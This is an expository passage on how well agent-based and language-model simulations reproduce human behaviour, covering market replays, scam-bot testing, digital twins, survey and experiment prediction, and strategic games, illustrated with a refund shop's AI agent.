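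Replaying recorded market orders becomes inaccurate as soon as the trading program being tested affects the price. If the program buys every share on offer at $100, the next seller in a real market will probably ask for more. In a replay, the next recorded order still has the price someone chose when that purchase hadn't happened, so the program appears able to buy large amounts cheaply.

To avoid this, *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) replaces the recording with a population of trading programs that send orders to a simulated exchange. The exchange matches buyers with sellers, and messages take time to arrive, as they do on a real network. If the tested program's purchases push the price up to $101, background programs that value the share at $100 start to sell, while those that follow trends start to buy. To isolate the tested program's effect, the tester can run the market twice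 from the same random starting point, once with the program's orders and once without, and compare the prices.

Modellers usually check such markets against patterns found in most real ones. Very large price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, and large changes tend to come close together. Different mixtures of traders can reproduce these patterns. After the purchase, the price may soon fall back to $100 if many traders have a firm view of the share's value, or keep rising if many follow trends. As with the shop's old claims, records from before the program's release can be consistent with both outcomes.

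Background traders with fixed rules also respond only to the current state of the market and never learn the tested program's habits. If the program buys a large block at 10 every morning, real traders will eventually notice and buy just before then. Simulated traders will do the same only if the tester writes or trains them to look for such habits.

### Scammers on Facebook's own software

*WES: Agent-based User Interaction Simulation on Real Infrastructure* (Ahlgren et al., 2020) describes a platform simulator that includes opponents who learn. In WW, Facebook's version of this Web-Enabled Simulation (WES), bots act through the company's real software instead of a simplified copy, while safeguards keep them apart from real users. A bot that sends a message runs into the same limits and bugs as a person would. This partly addresses Li and Tao's complaint that simulations neglect people's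 surroundings.

In the scam example, some bots play scammers and others play their targets. The targets can follow simple rules, and engineers can train the scammers by rewarding them for finding suitable victims. The engineers might then limit how many strangers an account can message, retrain the scammers, and see whether they find fewer victims.

Retraining the scammer bots after each change adds a strategic reaction that the driving and market simulators lacked. Like any search for ways to exploit an agent, this can uncover a weakness but can't show how many people will use it. Real scammers, unlike the bots, may give up or move to another platform. Ahlgren and colleagues present WES mainly as a research agenda, and comparing the bots' behaviour with that of real scammers would be separate work.

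*PolicySim* (2026) uses a small language model to play the users of a social network. It first checks whether the simulated users post and repost as real ones did, and whether opinions across the network develop realistically. It then looks for interventions that improve outcomes in the simulation. The match with past behaviour is some evidence for the simulation, but interventions are meant to change behaviour, and simulated users that fit the old data equally well could respond to them differently.

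### Believable societies and accurate ones

Simulated societies made of language models are often poorly checked. Larooij and Törnberg (2026) reviewed such work in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* and found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that the simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg think language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based models, because nobody can read a language model's behavioural rules the way they can read hand-written ones.

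Li and Tao argue that believable conversations are weak evidence because many different ways of making decisions can produce equally plausible text. They also criticise studies that present a few selected transcripts without measuring how much the results vary between runs.

Variation between people also matters. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Most compared the simulation with real data in some way, but fewer than half examined how much the simulated people differed from one another. Most of those that did found less variety than among humans, a result Wu and colleagues call an "average persona".

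Using an average persona can get the collective outcome completely wrong, as threshold models of crowd behaviour show. Suppose each of 100 customers will file a false claim once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 for the first customer to 99 for the last, rising by one each time. The first customer files unprompted, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 file. If every customer instead had the average threshold, 49.5, nobody would file first, so there would be no false claims. A survey that compared only average thresholds would show no difference between the two populations.

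Wu and colleagues raise another problem, which affects the last step of calibration. Many studies "predict" past events that may have been in the language model's training data. Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't always help, because the model may still recognise the event. So records that a modeller left out of the fitting may not be new to the language model.

### What happens when a persona becomes a bullet list

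A simulation can also depend on details that its builders considered unimportant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. They usually changed one thing at a time and ran each version 30 times.

In one of their simulations, Ye and colleagues ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two players with the same competitive persona, written as prose, a bullet list or a table. In each round, the players chose whether to cooperate or defect. They got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

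GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices when its persona was written as prose and in 23.0% when it was written as a bullet list. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek. Layout may not explain the whole effect, because the wording also differed slightly. The prose described a "strategic participant", while the bullets gave direct commands.

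Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same game in terms of morality or risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points. Changing how the program presented the earlier rounds shifted it by up to 6.2 points and had no statistically significant effect in the other three models.

Interaction often made the differences larger. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. Retaliation is a likely reason, since a single defection can set off many more. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini but shrank for DeepSeek. Testing a simulated person alone therefore doesn't show how much a detail will matter when simulated people interact.

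The other simulation was a social network of 100 users with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who could post, repost, reply or stay silent over 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured assortativity, a coefficient that is higher when users interact more with others of similar opinion. The table shows how much it shifted after four changes to the set-up.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
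|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose or bullets | 0.194* | 0.002 | 0.035* | 0.023 |
| How often users are active | 0.068* | 0.103* | 0.108* | 0.107* |
| How many past rounds users remember | 0.009 | 0.063* | 0.080* | 0.092* |
| Number of posts in the feed | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.015* | 0.008 |

\* Statistically significant.

A platform that used GPT-5.2 to study the size of its feed would have found practically no effect, while changing the layout of the personas shifted the same measure by 0.194. Counting posts, reposts and replies would not have revealed this distortion, because the simulated users chose the same type of action under both layouts 99.7% of the time. However, they directed it at the same person only 55.1% of the time.

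These two simulations used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to other systems. They do show that testing one set-up on one model is not enough.

Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. For exploratory findings, researchers should vary the prompt, the random seed and the model. To claim that a mechanism causes a pattern, they should also try plausible alternative designs. Predictions about a policy or intervention need the broadest checks and the most precise results.

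Researchers would write down the claim, list the choices that could affect it, and decide in advance which to vary. They would also separate choices that represent something real from those that don't. If false claims rise when simulated customers can talk to each other, the shop's result holds only where customers can't share tips. A rise when the personas are rewritten as bullet lists would mean the result depends on the software. After measuring these effects, the researchers would label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

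A claim that false refunds will stay below 2% after release is a prediction about an intervention, so the refund shop would need the most demanding audit. It could rewrite its personas, swap the language model, and vary how customers share tips to see whether the figure changes. But a stable figure can still be inaccurate, and Ye and colleagues say that the match with human behaviour needs separate testing. If the simulated customers are more honest than real ones under every model and format, the shop will get the same underestimate each time.

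## Simulated answers compared with surveys and experiments

A shop that wants to use simulated customers in place of real ones can start by asking both groups the same questions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues established this approach in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They described a person to a language model by traits such as age, race and political views, then asked how that person would answer a survey question. Repeating this with many descriptions produces sets of artificial respondents, which they called "silicon samples", according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026).

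Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer as different people. The political opinions it gave varied less than those of real respondents. The Pew Research Center tried surveys of digital twins in 2026. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that these surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

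The newest models usually get the direction of group differences right. On European opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5 was right 82.9% of the time and Opus 5.5 80.9%. A model that detected no differences would score 50%, but a statistical model based on demographics reached 76.8%, so the language models were only four to six points better.

### Simulating 1,052 people from their own accounts

After Smallville, Park and a larger team gave the model far more information about each person than demographics. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played games for money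 and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the survey in each participant's place. The researchers gave it different amounts of information about the person but always withheld the answer it had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interviewer's questions.

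The table shows how often each method matched participants' original answers. The last column is that figure divided by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

| Source of the answer | Match with the participant | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
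| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A much shorter interview would have done nearly as well. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Park and two coauthors designed the study and collected the data before founding the digital-twin company Simile, but revised the paper afterwards.

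### What normalised accuracy means

The study divides by people's own consistency because nobody can perfectly predict someone who agrees with a statement today and disagrees with it in two weeks. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this was a normalised figure, not the share of answers that matched. Predictions from demographics alone scored about 70% on the same scale.

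Normalised figures can look more impressive than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without simulating anyone. Measuring improvement over that baseline is more informative. The most common answer is right 59.3% of the time and people match their own answers 79.5% of the time, a gap of 20.2 percentage points. The model with interviews and survey answers closes 13.5 of those points, or about two thirds. With demographics, it closes 1.1 points, or about 5%.

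People's consistency isn't an upper limit on a simulation's accuracy either. Suppose everyone answers a question at random, saying yes 80% of the time and no the rest. Two answers from the same person then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A simulation that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or 118%.

### Digital twins on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) gives a much less favourable result. Its twins came from a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and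 willingness to share an article. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and answered the new questions in that person's place.

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 83%. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others also have twins who answer higher than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

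| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All 500 or more answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Twins given the full set of answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographics. The full answers did improve the correlation, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models and settings, and the best correlation they found was 0.23.

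The twins' averages also differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. A whole population of twins therefore estimates an average roughly as accurately as a sample of ten real people.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier test of twins from the same dataset, with results that seemed much better: an accuracy of 72%, or 88% when normalised. Accuracy can be this high even when correlation is low, as a small example shows.

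Suppose the refund shop asks ten customers to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to exaggerate damage to get a refund. Five customers answer 3 and five answer 5. Their twins also answer 3 or 5, and three of the five twins in each group match their customer.

1. Six twins are exactly right and four miss by two points, so the average miss is 0.8 points. The largest possible miss is six points, so accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6, or 87%.
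2. Two weeks later, nine customers repeat their answer and one changes it by two points. Their consistency is 1 − 0.2/6, or 97%.
3. Normalised accuracy is 87/97, or 90%.
4. Six pairs agree and four disagree, so the correlation is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2.

Tossing a coin for each customer would get five right on average instead of six, and would still have a normalised accuracy of 86%. The twins would be of very little use if the shop wanted to know which customers are more tolerant of exaggerated claims.

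The correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built with all the earlier answers might say 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

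### Five ways in which twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

A second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' responses were closest to those the model gave from demographics alone, so adding hundreds of answers about personality and preferences had changed them surprisingly little.

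The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.

The twins were also more likely than people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms and found online targeting less intrusive. If the shop asked such twins about its refund agent, it would probably hear too little criticism.

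Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and failed to show some well-known human biases. They showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The classic result was probably in the model's training data, so the twins could have reproduced it without sharing the bias.

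Park and colleagues looked for the same problems in their own simulations. With demographics alone, the model's answers agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. Other distortions shrank but remained:

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
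|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The correlations in the table mean that simulated people's opinions are too consistent with one another, while real people hold more unusual combinations of views. Barrie and Cerina (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* after comparing 28 models with the General Social Survey. In the shop, a simulated customer who distrusts big companies might also be more likely than a real one to approve of cheating them.

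The excessive rationality did not shrink at all, and the extra information made choices in the money games no easier to predict.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of prediction. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from interviews on similar subjects and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that the earlier questions often had not covered. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting to predict exercise. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, which may account for some of the difference. The test on new subjects is more relevant to the refund shop, whose customers have never met its agent.

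### Predicting the results of experiments

The shop may care more about what would change customers' behaviour than about which customers hold which opinion. Suppose it wants to add a notice that discourages false claims. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different notice, and compare the groups' answers. The difference in answers is the treatment effect.

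Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 social science experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate the answers in each group, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. These effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just reproducing results from that data.

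Predictions were less accurate for a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to pooled expert forecasts.

However, the simulated effects were around twice the real size, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at the Queensland University of Technology. Suppose one notice really cuts false claims by two percentage points and another by four, while the simulation predicts four and eight. The shop would choose the right notice but expect twice the savings it would actually get.

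It would also plan too small a trial to confirm the result. The number of participants needed is proportional to 1/effect², so a trial planned around twice the real effect would have only a quarter of the participants it needs.

Park and colleagues found larger exaggerations in their five experiments, with a median factor of 8.2 for simulations based on demographics and 4.9 for those based on interviews and survey answers. Five experiments are too few for a reliable estimate. Their measure also divides the effect by the spread of the answers, so it is too high when simulated people's answers vary too little. If the spread is 70% of the human one, a correctly predicted difference appears 1.4 times its actual size, which could explain only a small part of the factor of 8.2.

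A simulation can also produce an effect where people show none. In one of the five experiments, dehumanising descriptions had almost no effect on participants' willingness to harm others. The model that used demographics predicted a clear increase, and the model that used survey answers predicted a clear decrease. Only the simulations that used interviews also showed no clear effect.

Interactions, which are effects that depend on a second factor, seem harder to predict. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. In the shop, an interaction would be a notice that deters first-time customers but annoys loyal ones. A simulation might well get the notice's overall effect right but miss the difference between the two groups.

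Which groups a simulation predicts most accurately may also depend on the task. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted experimental results somewhat better for white and Republican samples, whereas Pew's twins were especially poor at reproducing Republicans' opinions. So the shop may not find out whose reactions the simulation gets wrong by checking for bias on opinion questions.

### Security and privacy choices

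People often say they value privacy and then give away their personal details, so security and privacy are a hard test for simulated people. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people and ran them on twelve models. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Scores averaged 66 on tests of attitudes and 56 on tests of behaviour.

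The behaviour scores are easy to misread. Each compares how common a behaviour is under two conditions, such as giving personal details on a casual website and on a formal one. A simulation with no difference between the conditions gets 50, not 0. If the behaviour is r times as common under the condition that encouraged it in the human study, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

for values of r from 1 to 100. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to an r of only 1.15. A score of 95 takes an r of 63, and the formula makes no reference to how large the human effect was. Some of the scores above 95 that Li and colleagues report may therefore come from greatly exaggerated effects.

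Whether an effect appeared could depend on how the tester wrote the personas. One experiment tested whether people are more willing to give real information when a website links to its privacy policy. Personas with a general attitude to privacy gave false information in at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link. Personas written for that situation gave false information in all 100 cases without the link and in 21 with it, which was much closer to the human result.

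But personas written for the situation gave less realistic answers about attitudes. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 of these personas gave the strongest possible answer. Among personas with a general attitude to privacy, 461 gave that answer, and many of the others mentioned ordinary obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

Larger models were often worse. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer didn't help. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating careless decisions. Newer models have since outperformed all twelve, but Park and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 was excessively rational, which suggests that the problem remains.

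### The case for simulated respondents

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, acknowledge most of these faults but think researchers can overcome them. They list five challenges: too little variety, bias in simulating particular groups, a tendency to please, humanlike results produced by processes unlike a human's, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They note that most studies have tried only a few of the methods that could help. Among other things, they recommend using interviews in place of demographic labels, training on social science data, and asking the model to predict a person's answer as an expert would instead of role-playing that person.

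The agents' tendency to please was already a problem in Smallville. Anthis and colleagues note that training language models to be helpful and agreeable can make them worse at simulating people.

Anthis told Stanford University (2025) that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Since then, Park and colleagues have used interviews and survey answers to roughly halve seven of the eight distortions they measured. When they also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers, its accuracy on the General Social Survey reached 75.2%. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies they had never seen (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*).

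Newer models aren't better in every respect, though. When given only demographics, the older GPT-4o showed little of the reduced variety that Park and colleagues found in Opus 5.5.

The two sides disagree less about what simulations are good for today. Anthis and colleagues recommend them for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. The shop could reasonably use simulated customers to pick five notices out of fifty, then try those five on real customers. If those five are poor choices, the shop loses a little time. The shop would need far stronger evidence to rely on a forecast that fewer than 2% of customers will cheat the agent. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies another use, in which model predictions supplement human answers instead of replacing them.

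### Respondents who never meet the agent

The people in these studies answer questions or react to messages that a researcher has chosen. They don't deal with the same agent for weeks, learn what it allows, or tell their friends. Outside the money games, they also have little to gain by choosing one answer over another. So even a twin that matched all of a customer's answers would show the shop only what that customer thought before gaining experience with the agent.

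The shop could supply the missing knowledge in a survey experiment by telling half of its simulated customers that the agent pays upset people without asking for a photo, then asking everyone whether they would make a false claim. But simulations tend to exaggerate the effect of a message, which would make the predicted rise in cheating too large. Peng and colleagues also found that twins matched people less well on questions where some answers are more respectable, and seemed to favour those answers. That would make the predicted rise too small. The shop wouldn't know which error was larger, and the experiment couldn't show how many customers would learn about the loophole.

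Normalised accuracy is particularly misleading when people learn, because it counts every changed answer as noise. Suppose 100 customers say they would send a photo with a claim, and their twins all give the same answer. Over the next two weeks, 40 customers learn that the agent doesn't require a photo and change their answer. Consistency across all 100 customers falls to 60%, so the twins' normalised accuracy rises from 100% to 167%, even though the twins are now wrong about those 40 customers.

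## Simulated players compared with people in strategic games

A customer considering a false claim has to guess how the shop will respond, and the shop has to guess what customers will try. Economists study such choices using games in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The players win real money and the researchers know every payoff, so games offer some of the closest laboratory evidence on strategic reactions.

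### Levels of reasoning in the 11–20 game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game to measure how far ahead people think. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 requires no thought about the other player, so economists call it level 0. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20, asks for 19, and gets 39 if that guess is right. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. In the refund shop, a level-0 customer describes the damage. A level-1 customer expects the agent to believe upset messages and sends one about an intact parcel. A level-2 customer expects the shop to have noticed those messages and invents a different story.

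Thinking further ahead than everyone else doesn't increase a player's average winnings. The table uses the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players, mostly as Manning and Horton (2025) list them in *General Social Agents*. The last column shows the average winnings from each request against those players.

| Request | Level | Share of players | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 20.0 |
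| 19 | 1 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 14.2 or less |

For example, a player who asks for 17 earns the bonus when the other player asks for 18. Since 30% of players asked for 18, asking for 17 earns 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 on average. Standard game theory predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In this game, that would mean half of all players asking for 15 or 16, but only 7% did.

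### Models that ask for 19

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the rules to eight language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, in 1,000 separate sessions each. GPT-4 requested 19 every time. Most of the others also requested 19 or 20 most often, while GPT-3.5's requests varied more than people's. No model's requests matched the human distribution.

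An agent trained against GPT-4 would learn to ask for 18 shekels and win 38 in every game. Against Arad and Rubinstein's human players, it would average 20.4 shekels by asking for 18, less than it would by asking for 17.

The models also responded poorly to changed incentives. In one variant, a request for 20 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In another, every request below 20 pays 17, so undercutting by several shekels costs no more than undercutting by one. In the original game, 12% of people asked for 19, compared with 47% in the first variant and 40% in the second. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played as they had in the original game. Gao and colleagues report that people's choices in the second variant did not differ significantly from those in the original, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 12% to 40%.

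Changing the prompt did little to make the models play like people. GPT-4 still asked for 19 when the researchers told it to think step by step or to play as a human. Translating the rules into Chinese moved it to 20 in nearly every session. Adding the demographic details of 143 Americans did not make the models' choices more varied, and models that saw sample answers tended to copy them. Gao and colleagues got a statistically acceptable match only by training GPT-4o on the original players' choices and then comparing it with those same choices. They note that this doesn't show how the trained model would play in a new situation.

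Some models misunderstood the 11–20 game. Claude 3 Opus, for example, sometimes explained that asking for 20 would earn the bonus if the other player asked for 19. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but they won't necessarily play more like people. GPT-4 understood the game better than GPT-3.5, yet its choices were no closer to the human distribution. Humanlike play in famous games may also come partly from memory, since the models could recite the rules of a more famous guessing game in 75% to 100% of attempts but almost never those of the 11–20 game.

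### Simulated players selected on one game and tested on others

Manning and Horton had more success by giving different simulated players different levels of reasoning:

1. They wrote ten instructions, most based on the theory of levels, such as "You vary between a 1 and 2-level thinker."
2. GPT-4o played the original game 100 times under each instruction.
3. An optimisation program found the mixture of instructions whose combined choices came closest to those of the 108 people. Players who varied between levels 1 and 3 made up 47% of the mixture, and players who varied between levels 0 and 5 made up 34%.
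4. The researchers kept this mixture fixed and tried it on the two variants.

They measured the error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the original game, the mixture reduced the error from 2.7 for plain GPT-4o to 0.3. In the variants, which had not been used in the selection, it fell from 0.95 to 0.28 and from 0.93 to 0.15.

Testing on the variants was essential. Manning and Horton also built a population from instructions such as "You always pick 17". It fitted the original game perfectly but made the same choices in the variants, where it did worse than plain GPT-4o. A modeller who assumes that 2% of refund claims will always be false makes the same mistake of treating behaviour as fixed when conditions change.

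In the next test, 955 people recruited online played four new games with different number ranges. The selected simulated players predicted these people's choices with 53% to 73% less error than plain GPT-4o. In two of the games, they also predicted the choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did.

For the largest test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the number range, the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random, and the final analysis covered 4,249 people playing 1,490 of them. The table shows how much more probability, on average, the selected players gave to people's actual choices than other methods did.

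| Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a standard formula for levels of reasoning | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 |

Treating every option as equally likely (last row) predicted people's choices better than plain GPT-4o, the formula or the equilibrium did. The selected players improved on it only modestly. Their most likely choice matched a person's choice 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess.

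The games were a random sample, so the averages apply to the whole family of games but may not hold outside it. Each person played only once, without seeing any results. Manning and Horton suggest that language-model players are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique because they can read a new policy and reason about it. Their experiments support this for people's first response to rules they have just read. But the refund shop's customers never see the agent's rules and have to learn them from their own claims and other people's tips. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company whose software runs such simulations.

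The refund shop could use the same method. It would select instructions for its simulated customers using records from the old agent, which always asked for a photo. It would then check the simulated customers' predictions against the behavior of randomly chosen real customers for whom it had dropped the photo requirement.

### Adapting over many rounds

Repeated games show whether players change their behaviour as they learn about an opponent. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) changed the opponent's strategy midway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models adjusted, but more slowly than people did. If simulated customers adapted this slowly, a test would show the use of a loophole spreading later than it would among real customers.

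People also cooperate more when they expect the game to continue, because defecting now can hurt them later. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews two studies in which language models largely ignored whether the game was likely to continue. When two copies of GPT-3.5 played each other, the chance of another round made little difference to how much they cooperated. GPT-4 didn't respond to that chance either, and it was unforgiving after a single defection. Simulated customers with the same weakness might treat a shop they will never use again like one they buy from every week.

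The tester also decides how much a simulated player can remember. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) had models play 150 rounds of an inspection game, as an employee facing an employer, but showed them only the last ten rounds. The limit was meant to approximate human working memory and to save money. In a refund simulation, the same limit would make a simulated customer forget any loophole found more than ten claims ago.

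### A market without the bubble

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a market that often produces price bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and trading lasts 30 periods. Each period, a share pays either 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, for an average of 0.70. Cash earns 5% interest per period, so 14 units of cash also earn 0.70. At the end, every share can be exchanged for 14 units, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

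People often pay far more than 14 because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models, using 20 copies of that model per market. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| People | 20.7 |
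| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

A trading agent that buys whenever prices rise would look harmless in a market of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies, because prices there hardly move. In a market of people, it could buy into a bubble and make it larger.

Some models came closer to human behaviour. Grok-2's markets had a bubble and a crash, though much smaller than those in human markets. Henning and colleagues put all six models together in three markets, one of which produced a noticeable bubble. Three markets are too few to show whether mixing models makes bubbles more likely. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

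### Models and students in a geopolitical crisis

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, faced the same decisions as groups of students in four crisis exercises. In one on tensions over Greenland, for example, each group played a government or bloc and chose one economic, one security and one political action from a list. Three exercises had a second round.

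In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each list had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. The models therefore did about as well as chance in the second round, although with only 45 decisions the figures are rough.

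The models may have adapted badly, or they may have lacked the information they needed to adapt. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again. The published prompt asked each model to choose for every government in both rounds in a single reply, so the model could not know what the students had done. A fairer test of adaptation would have given the models the students' first-round results before asking for the second-round choices.

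Solopova and colleagues also found that the reasons all six models gave for their choices were mostly about stability and cooperation, and rarely about gaining power over a rival. A simulated customer with the same outlook might seldom look for ways to take advantage of the shop.

### People who exploit cooperative machines

Even a perfect simulation of how people treat each other could be wrong about how they treat an AI agent. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) compared how people treat human and AI partners, using nine experiments with five games, according to the NOMIS Foundation. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but cooperated less with AI partners, and only when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not machines.

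In the Trust game, one of the games used, the first player can either end the game at once with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either split the points, 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. An AI that always trusts therefore lets the second player gain 30 more points by betraying it than by sharing.

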